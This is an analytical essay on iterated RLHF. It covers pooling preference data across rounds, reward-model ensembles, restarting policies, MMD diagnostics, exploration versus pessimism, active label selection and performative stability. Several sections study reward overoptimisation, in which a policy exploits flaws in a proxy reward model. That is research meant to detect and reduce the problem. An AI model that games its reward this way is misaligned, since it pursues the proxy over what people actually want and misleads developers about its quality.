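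Still, the trend rests on only two model sizes, which differ by a factor of 2.3 and are both tiny by current standards. With larger models, it might continue until a cross-round ensemble overtakes the newest model, or it might stop at the level that pooling already reaches. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models overoptimise less even without an ensemble, which leaves less for an ensemble to fix.

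### Restarting, interpolating or continuing

The third decision, where the policy starts each round, had a large effect. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust. At any given KL divergence, restarting with pooled data gave a gold reward at least as high as continuing from the previous round's final policy or interpolating between that round's starting and final weights.

Continuing from the final policy worked badly. The policy overoptimised in rounds 1 and 2, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. A restarted policy whose reward models learned from sampled data improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy. Long optimisation concentrates the policy's probability on a few ways of answering, and PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. If the policy gives a good answer once in 10,000 attempts,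 training will rarely produce one for a better reward model to reward.

Interpolation came in between, with an average gold reward that improved steadily from round to round but did not catch up with restarting. Moving the weights part of the way back reverses some of the overoptimisation, but the seeds that had overoptimised most strongly did not recover. Interpolation gained a lot from the larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that with more rounds it could match or overtake restarting.

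Restarting also makes the policy relearn the same things every round, so it can never move further from the supervised model than one run of PPO takes it. This matters little over four rounds of 6,000 steps, but could matter more in a long project whose policy keeps improving.

The fixed run length also puts continuing from the previous policy at a disadvantage. An overoptimised final policy affects the next round through the responses it supplies for labelling, and if training continues from that policy instead of restarting, the next round also inherits its weights. Continuing might work much better if each round stopped near the peak of the gold reward or used a stronger KL penalty. Wolf and colleagues similarly stress early stopping for any starting point other than the supervised model.

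They compare methods mainly at round 4 because, they say, every method did best in the last round. But they also report that the continued policy got worse after overoptimising in round 2, which contradicts this. For that policy, the round 4 comparison shows what happens if nobody intervenes, whereas a developer who was watching quality would have stopped or restarted.

### Which settings each comparison used

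The three decisions interact, so each comparison applies only to the settings that Wolf and colleagues held fixed.

| What varied | Preference data | Reward function | Starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Varied | Newest model | Supervised model |
| Reward function | Each model's own round | Varied | Supervised model |
| Starting policy | Sampled evenly from all rounds | Newest model | Varied |

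They state the settings in the first row directly. Those in the second row follow from what they report. Each model must have learned from its own round's labels, because the models they combined had learned from "significantly different" distributions of prompts and responses, and they present combining models as an alternative to pooling. The policy must have restarted from the supervised model, because the curves overlap below 50 nats, and a policy that continued from an earlier round would have begun at a much larger divergence. The third row is less certain. The restarted run that they call the counterpart of the continued one used sampled data, and nothing indicates that they combined reward models there.

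No comparison in the table combines reward models that were each trained on pooled data, although this combination is the most relevant to a developer who already pools. In round 4, the four models would have learned from 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 prompts. The three older models could help only by cancelling random errors, yet an equal average would give them three-quarters of the weight. A seed ensemble trained on the full pool seems more promising because all its members would have learned from all 4,000 prompts, but it would require extra training runs. The experiment gives no direct evidence about this option either.

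The experiment also does not include a combined reward with a continuing policy. Restarting gives the round 1 model its best chance to be useful, because each new run begins from the policy that supplied that model's training data. If coverage of the starting region mattered a great deal, the mean should have beaten the newest model early in the run, but their curves were alike up to 50 nats. A continuing policy starts further away, so the older models would probably be less useful to it. The lack of a clear gain is therefore more informative, because the experiment tested the mean in fairly favourable conditions.

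### Is the comparison with pooled data fair?

The main comparison is between several reward models, each trained on 1,000 prompts, and a single model trained on all 4,000. Both options use the same total number of labels, so this is the relevant comparison for a developer with a fixed labelling budget. But it provides little evidence about the merits of ensembles in general, because every ensemble member is a much weaker model than the one trained on all 4,000 prompts.

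Averaging can remove random errors from weak reward models, but it can't add anything that none of them has learned. Suppose that in 1% of labelled pairs only one answer contains a factual error, and that a reward model needs about 30 such pairs to learn to penalise these errors. If each round supplies 10, no model trained on a single round learns the penalty, so their average doesn't include it. By round 4 the pooled data contain 40 such pairs, enough for a model trained on all of them to learn it. Taking the minimum of the single-round models' rewards or averaging their weights fails for the same reason as averaging their rewards.

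The experiment also used little data by the standards of earlier work, less than the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiments. That threshold evidently doesn't carry over exactly, since 1,000 prompts were enough here to improve the policy before it overoptimised. Even so, each member trained on so little data that the results may not apply to projects like Llama 2, which had more than a million comparisons. With that much data, quadrupling the pool should help less, and the older models would be reasonably accurate on the responses they trained on.

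Wolf and colleagues present the combined reward models partly as a way to save compute. Weight averaging does save compute, because it uses a single model and no extra training, but it is doubtful that taking the mean of the models' rewards does. PPO collected 256 responses at a time and went over them four times in batches of 32, making 32 updates from each set. If each of the 6,000 steps was one update, a round used about 48,000 responses. In round 4, an ensemble of four would therefore need about 144,000 more forward passes than a single model.

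Pooling in round 4 adds 3,000 prompts to the reward model's training. With one pair per prompt and five passes over the data, that comes to 30,000 response evaluations. Each one includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 90,000 forward passes. On these figures, pooling takes less compute than the ensemble as well as performing better, and it doesn't require four models in memory. With much more labelled data per round, pooling would take more compute than the ensemble. If a developer has the old reward models but not the old labels, for instance after deleting the labels for privacy reasons, combining the models is the only way to use earlier rounds.

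### Seeds and the size of the differences

The baseline runs that optimised the newest reward model used four random seeds, and the other configurations used eight. Uneven numbers do not bias the comparison, but they make the baseline's average less certain. If gold reward varies between seeds with standard deviation s, the difference between an average over four seeds and one over eight has a standard error of

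s × √(1/4 + 1/8) = 0.61s.

With so few runs, a conventional significance test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was nearly 2s. The test could easily have missed a smaller gain from the mean objective, and s is large when a few seeds overoptimise strongly and the rest don't. So the lack of a significant gain from the mean rules out a dramatic improvement in this set-up, but not a moderate improvement or a moderate loss.

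Wolf and colleagues report the comparisons as curves of gold reward against KL divergence, with no table of values. The curves show where in the run one option begins to outperform the others, which a single final score would not. But without figures at a stated stopping point, readers cannot tell how much gold reward pooling adds, or compare the gain from doubling the reward model's size with the gain from another 1,000 labels. The ranking of pooled data above the alternatives is the best-supported result, since it appeared in both round 2 and round 4, while the evidence for the ranking of the reward functions is much weaker.

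### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Average gold reward can hide what happens to the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on policy optimisation. Wolf and colleagues therefore also use a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the full distributions of the proxy's and the gold model's scores.

The calculation has two steps. The first rescales each model's scores to an average of zero and a variance of one, so that two reward models that differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor count as identical. The second measures how similar the two sets of scores are, using a function that is 1 for equal scores and falls towards zero as they move apart:

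similarity(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly it falls. Then

MMD² = average similarity between two gold scores + average similarity between two proxy scores − 2 × average similarity between a gold score and a proxy score.

If the two distributions are the same, scores are as similar between the models as within each one, and the result is zero. Wolf and colleagues use a version that doesn't compare a score with itself, which corrects a small bias.

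With pooled data, MMD fell early in a run as the policy's responses became more like those the reward model was trained on, then rose again at high KL divergence. The rise occurred in all four rounds and was fastest in the first. It is consistent with the usual view that a reward model becomes unreliable once the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data. It also shows that the mismatch persisted in later rounds, even though the average scores had moved closer together.

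MMD has a serious weakness, however. It compares the two collections of scores without using information about which response each score belongs to. In this invented example, a gold model and two proxies score four responses to the same prompt. The scores are standardised, and ℓ is 1.

| Response | Gold | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −0.58 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −0.58 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −0.58 | −1 |
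| D | 1 | 1.73 | −1 |
| MMD² from gold | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

Proxy 1 never scores a worse response above a better one, although it wrongly gives C the same score as A and B. Proxy 2 scores every response wrongly and would train the policy to produce the worst ones. Yet proxy 2 is a perfect match by MMD, because both it and the gold model give two responses a score of 1 and two a score of −1.

The standardisation can also hide overoptimisation, which typically appears as a rising average proxy score and a falling average gold score. If the scores at each checkpoint are standardised separately, both averages become zero. The standardised scores can also suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. Bradley-Terry scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt without changing any comparison, so two models that agree on every comparison may have different score distributions across the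 2,000 evaluation prompts.

In Wolf and colleagues' results, MMD doesn't rank the methods by quality. In round 4, a reward model trained only on the latest labels had a consistently low MMD, but it led to a lower gold reward than pooling did and was the slowest of the three data options to close the gap between the average scores. A low MMD is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise. A paired measure, such as the share of response pairs that the proxy and the gold model put in the same order, would detect the failure in the table, because proxy 2 would score zero on it.

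### Later and larger tests

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of this experiment and no larger multi-round comparison of reward functions. The closest work is the off-policy correction by Ackermann and colleagues, which also retrains the reward model as the policy changes but never combines reward models.

Other research on iterated RLHF often takes the reward function as given. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), for example, defines a procedure that adds each round's labels to all the earlier ones, trains one reward model on the result and optimises the policy against that model. This definition settles two of the three decisions from the start. The paper focuses instead on which responses are collected for labelling. These ordinarily depend on the policy's own randomness, but the paper describes later methods that deliberately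 seek out responses whose quality is uncertain. A disagreement penalty does nearly the opposite, steering the policy away from such responses.

The most useful follow-up would train all the reward models on pooled data and compare the newest one with a seed ensemble and a cross-round ensemble, using equal numbers of seeds and a stopping rule fixed in advance. Running this experiment with both a restarted and a continued policy would show whether older models help mainly when the policy returns to the kind of outputs they were trained on. Repeating it with reward models of a billion parameters or more would show whether the improvement between 70 and 160 million parameters continues.

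## How the chosen reward shapes the next round's labels

The reward function determines which responses the policy learns to produce, and if another round follows, people label those responses to train the next reward model. The minimum objective and the disagreement penalty steer the policy towards responses on which the reward models agree. This may protect quality in the current round, but it can leave the next round with very few labels for responses on which the models disagree.

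### An untested type of answer over two rounds

In this invented example, three reward models correctly score familiar answers at 1.0. Their training data contained almost no answers that begin with a clarifying question, and they score these at 0, 1.5 and 3.0. Such answers therefore have a mean score of 1.5, a lowest score of 0 and, with λ = 0.5, a penalised score of 0.75. They score higher than familiar answers under the mean objective but lower under both conservative objectives.

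Suppose the mean objective leads the policy to ask a clarifying question in 90% of its responses, while a conservative objective leads it to ask one only once in 10,000 responses. The supervised model asks one once in 1,000. The developer then collects 1,000 labels, each comparing a response from the new policy with one from the supervised model. After training on the mean, about 900 of the pairs compare a clarifying question with a familiar kind of answer, which is enough to settle which is better. After conservative training, only about one pair does, which is too few, so a conservative policy will avoid clarifying questions again in round 2.

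The table gives the policy's average true reward in each round. The new type has a true reward of 3 in the good case and 0 in the bad case.

| Objective | Good case, round 1 | Good case, round 2 | Bad case, round 1 | Bad case, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Conservative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Over two rounds, trying the new type gains 3.6 points in the good case and loses 0.9 in the bad one, so it is worth doing if the good case is more than 20% likely. With only one round, the probability would have to exceed 33%. With ten, 5% would be enough, because the gain recurs every round while the loss occurs only once. The argument for caution is therefore strongest in the last round.

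Many developers release only the final policy. In that case, poor answers in round 1 use up labelling time but reach no users, so the round 1 reward function should be judged by how much the resulting labels improve later reward models. This assumes that policy training starts afresh each round, because continuing from an overoptimised policy worked badly in the four-round experiment.

However, a policy trained on the mean reward tries new types of response only when their mean score happens to be higher than that of familiar answers. If the three reward models had scored clarifying questions at −1, 0.5 and 2, the mean would have been 0.5 and the policy would have avoided them, even though one model scored them twice as high as familiar answers.

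### Pessimism for fixed data, exploration for new labels

In theory, which reward to optimise depends on whether the developer can buy more labels. Xiong and colleagues analyse both cases in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

If the data are fixed, they recommend pessimism. The policy π should maximise

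average r(x, y) − c × U(π) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here r is the reward model fitted to the labels, c sets the weight on uncertainty and π_ref is the supervised policy. The uncertainty is

U(π) = √(dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d),

where d is the difference between the average features of π's responses and the supervised policy's. This has the same form as Zhang, Ton and colleagues' last-layer estimate, but Σ is built from the difference between the two responses in each labelled pair instead of from single responses. Uncertainty is therefore high if π differs from the supervised policy in ways that labelled pairs rarely did.

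Suppose a separate feature is 1 if a response asks a clarifying question and 0 if it doesn't, and the constant added to the diagonal of Σ is 1. A policy that always asks a clarifying question then has an uncertainty of about 0.71 after one informative pair and 0.03 after 900 such pairs.

With high probability, the resulting policy's true objective (true reward less the KL penalty) is at most 2c × U(π) below that of any other policy π. U is zero for the supervised policy, so the new policy should be at least as good as the supervised one, however poor the data are. But if the best policy relies on an untested type of answer, U is large for that policy and the new policy could fall far short of it, so pessimism gives no assurance of finding a much better policy.

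If the developer can collect more labels, Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main policy π₁ maximises the same objective without the uncertainty term, as in ordinary RLHF. The second policy, which they call the enhancer, maximises the uncertainty of its difference from π₁,

c × (sum over prompts of √(dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)),

where d is now the difference between the two policies' average features for a prompt. The enhancer may move away from π₁ only as long as β times the KL divergence between them is no larger than this uncertainty. People then compare one response from each policy, so the pairs tend to differ in exactly the features that earlier labels left uncertain. If the existing data already cover the relevant differences well, the supervised policy can take the enhancer's place.

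A simpler form of exploration, usually called optimism, adds the uncertainty to the reward instead of subtracting it. With a coefficient of 0.5 on the variance, the clarifying question in the example would score 2.25 instead of 0.75.

With an enhancer, the number of labels needed to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as d²/(γ²ε²), where d now stands for the number of features. The starting data need not cover the best policy's answers. The constant γ shrinks almost exponentially as the largest possible reward grows, because labels that nearly always favour one response give little information about how much better it is. Raising the largest possible reward from 2 to 4 multiplies the required number of labels by about 35. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that guarantees for several methods based on optimism also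 depend exponentially on some parameters. It proposes a sampling scheme whose total shortfall during learning grows only polynomially.

Xiong and colleagues' experiments give more support for collecting fresh labels than for deliberate exploration. They used a 3-billion-parameter policy, a 13-billion-parameter gold model and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Training on about 77,000 existing comparisons gave a gold reward of 2.15. Replacing 52,000 of these with fresh comparisons, collected over three rounds, raised it to 2.67. However, a method that collected no new labels but had a reward model label the policy's own responses reached 2.59. The second response in each fresh pair came from the starting policy, so this comparison did not test an enhancer that seeks out uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues explain that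 such a policy is hard to compute for a neural network and that practitioners use substitutes such as best-of-n.

### Choosing what to label by disagreement

A developer can also explore without a second policy, by generating more candidates than people can label and choosing for labelling the comparisons on which reward models disagree most. This could save a lot of labelling time. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each take one person about four years of full-time work.

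In their own test, choosing comparisons this way did not reduce the number of labels needed. They used human comparisons of Reddit summaries and an ensemble of 417-million-parameter reward models, which differed in the initial random weights of the final layer and in the sample of data each was trained on. At each step they drew 16 existing comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that looked most informative, until they had 4,096 labels. Three ways of choosing that comparison, including picking the one on which the models' predictions varied most, gave no better held-out accuracy than choosing at random.

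Gleave and Irving then trained ensembles on labels drawn from a model with known probabilities, so they could measure each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement among the models and their error was about 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore only weakly predicted where the models were wrong, even without inconsistent human labellers. Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They also note that they could only choose pairs to label from an existing set, which may understate what active choice can achieve, and that they tested only summarisation. By their count, a similar method had helped in about three-quarters of Christiano and colleagues' games and robot tasks.

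Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, obtained a much better result. For each prompt, a fixed Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses, an algorithm selected two, and a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the label. They compared four ways of selecting the pair:

- Passive choice samples two responses from the language model.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted rewards and uses no estimate of uncertainty.
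- Infomax selects the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most between versions of the reward model.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one version of the reward model at random and takes its highest-scoring response, then draws further versions until one has a different favourite.

Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer labels than the other methods to reach high win rates. Infomax can select two poor responses for labelling just because the reward model's predicted preference between them is uncertain. Double Thompson sampling selects neither unless some version of the reward model ranks one of them first.

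The language model never changed in that study, so it did not test the full loop. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) did, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and labels simulated by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It updated both the policy and a separate, learned reward model after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, and the method selected the pair whose preference probability varied most across an ensemble of 100 small heads on the learned reward model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this policy matched one trained by ordinary single-round RLHF on 200,000.

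That tenfold saving combines the effects of frequent updates and active choice. Updating after every 64 labels with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than a single round, as did a version that ran in rounds of 25,600 labels. The 25,600-label version pooled all the data, trained a new reward model each round and restarted the policy from the supervised model, the same choices that worked best in the four-round experiment. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported twofold to fivefold savings.

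The projected 1,000-fold saving in labels once the method has a million of them is little more than a guess, because it requires extending the curve for ordinary RLHF from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data. The same simulator supplied the labels and evaluated the final policies, so any bias in it would have raised the win rate of a policy that learned the bias efficiently.

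### Why active choice helped in some studies and not others

Gleave and Irving's explanation, that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too alike, must be incomplete. The two later studies built every member on a single shared transformer, which ought to make the members even more alike, but they preserved disagreement in other ways. Dwaracherla and colleagues pulled the weights back towards their random starting values during training. Asghari and colleagues added the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each head's output. Training fits the sum to the labels, but where labels are scarce the random networks still differ, so the heads disagree.

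The number of available comparisons may matter as much. Gleave and Irving chose from 16 existing pairs at a time, whereas 16 responses to one prompt form 120 possible pairs and 100 responses form 4,950. Two random responses are often nearly the same. In a sentiment classification example from Asghari and colleagues, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Random sampling might waste a label on a pair like the first, which a selection algorithm could avoid.

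The studies also measured different outcomes. Gleave and Irving measured the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries, while Dwaracherla and colleagues measured the quality of the response that the reward model ranked first among many candidates. Concentrating labels on the best candidates should improve the second measure a lot and perhaps barely improve the first. The second is more relevant to RLHF, because optimisation depends on how the reward model ranks the highest-scoring responses.

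The gains from active choice could be smaller with human labellers. Both successful studies used a Bradley-Terry simulator, which produces noisy labels from one consistent set of preferences. Real labellers differ in what they value, and reward models may disagree most on the same responses that people disagree on. Active choice would then collect many labels that depend mostly on who gave them.

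### Searching for overrated responses

Adversarial training of reward models, a 2025 approach, searches for responses that a reward model overrates and adds them to its training data. One way to find them is to train a separate policy to raise one reward model's score while lowering another's. This training would favour, for example, a response that one model scores at 6.0 and another at 0.5 over an honest answer that both score near 2.

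The search produces responses on which the reward models disagree, whereas a conservative objective steers the policy away from them. The search can also find an exploit before the main policy does, which may prevent a round of training on a flawed reward.

Disputed responses are difficult to label. A developer could automatically mark them as worse than ordinary answers, but this would train the next reward model to penalise responses because earlier models disagreed about them. In the clarifying question example, the models' scores range from 0 to 3.0, so the search would find the new type of response and the automatic label would teach the next reward model to reject it, even in the case where it is good. A human label avoids this mistake. The search also can't find errors that both models make, and the search policy may discover exploits that the main policy would never have reached.

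### One reward for the policy, another rule for the labels

The two theoretical prescriptions conflict only if the same reward function must both train the released policy and determine which responses to label. A developer can instead train the released policy on a conservative reward and choose what to label by a different rule. In the two-round example, the conservative policy would score 1.0 in round 1 while a separate exploratory policy supplied responses for labelling. In round 2, the released policy would score 2.8 in the good case and 1.0 in the bad case. Compared with the mean objective, this approach would score 1.8 points lower in round 1 of the good case but avoid the loss in the bad case.

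Asghari and colleagues partly separate choosing labels from training the policy. Their ensemble only chooses which pairs to label, and the policy trains on a single reward estimate with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Even with frequent new labels, performance collapsed after some number of batches, until they added a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal. None of these studies combined active label selection with a policy objective that uses the ensemble's minimum reward or penalises disagreement, so full separation is a reasonable proposal that they have not tested directly.

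A selection rule can only pick from the candidates it is given, so their source matters a great deal. If the conservative policy asks a clarifying question once in 10,000 answers, only about 0.16% of prompts will have one among 16 candidates. The candidates should therefore include some from the supervised model, an earlier policy or a policy trained on an optimistic reward. If the labels come from real users instead of paid labellers, those users will also see the untested responses, so a developer might limit exploration to low-risk prompts.

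Some comparisons should still be chosen at random. Afrin and Shihab proved that disagreement between reward models can't reveal errors the models share, so labelling only disputed responses could leave those errors uncorrected for many rounds. Random comparisons would catch some of them, if the labellers don't make the same mistakes.

### Does retraining settle down?

If developers keep collecting labels and retraining, the reward model might eventually stop changing. Wolf and colleagues describe this using performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they are later applied to. A reward model with parameters φ leads to a policy whose responses form a distribution D(φ). The reward model is performatively stable if φ gives the lowest expected loss on D(φ). Retraining the reward model on those responses would then return the same model.

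Wolf and colleagues give three conditions for repeated retraining to converge to a unique stable model at a steady rate:

- The loss is jointly smooth, so its gradient changes by at most L times any change in the parameters or the data.
- The loss is strongly convex, so it curves upwards by at least m in every direction and has a single minimum.
- The distribution of responses has limited sensitivity, so it moves by at most s times any change in φ.

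These constants must also satisfy Ls < m. Suppose two reward models are a distance D apart. The responses they induce differ by at most sD, which changes the gradient of the next training loss by at most LsD. Strong convexity then limits the distance between the two retrained models to LsD/m. Since Ls/m is below 1, each round brings the reward model closer to the stable one. If Ls/m is 0.5, the distance remaining after four rounds is at most one-sixteenth of the original.

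A toy reward model with one parameter, the weight it gives to length, shows what can happen otherwise. The larger this weight, the longer the policy's answers become and the less labellers value extra words. Suppose the best weight for the next round's data is 1 − s × (the current weight), and the first policy's data correspond to a current weight of 0. Suppose also that training minimises squared error, so that L and m are both 1.

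| Training data | s | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest round | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Newest round | 1.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.75 | −1.63 | 3.44 |
| All rounds pooled | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The weight on length approaches its stable value of 0.67 when sensitivity is low, but with high sensitivity, training on the newest data produces a reward that alternates between favouring and punishing length, by more each time. Pooling averages these alternating corrections, and the weight settles near its stable value of 0.4. Averaging k reward models from different rounds should have a similar damping effect, because the newest model has only 1/k of the influence on the reward, but it also slows useful corrections.

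Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO is not guaranteed to meet the sensitivity condition, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. Suppose the reference policy writes two answers equally often and the reward model prefers one of them by 0.001 points. With the KL coefficient of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, the optimal policy writes that answer 99.995% of the time. If retraining reverses the preference, the share falls to 0.005%. With a coefficient of 0.1, the same reversal would move the share only from 50.25% to 49.75%. Real PPO runs stop well before they reach the optimal policy, which reduces the swing. A stronger KL penalty is still the most direct way to make the loop less sensitive.

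The loss also fails the convexity condition. With a neural network it has many minima, and even with a linear reward model it has a flat direction if the model includes a constant added to every score. Convergence may still happen in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A reward model can be stable without being good, because stability depends only on the responses that its own policy produces. If a conservative policy never asks clarifying questions, each round's labels contain almost no information about them. Retraining could then leave the reward model unchanged indefinitely, even if people would much prefer responses that the policy never produces.
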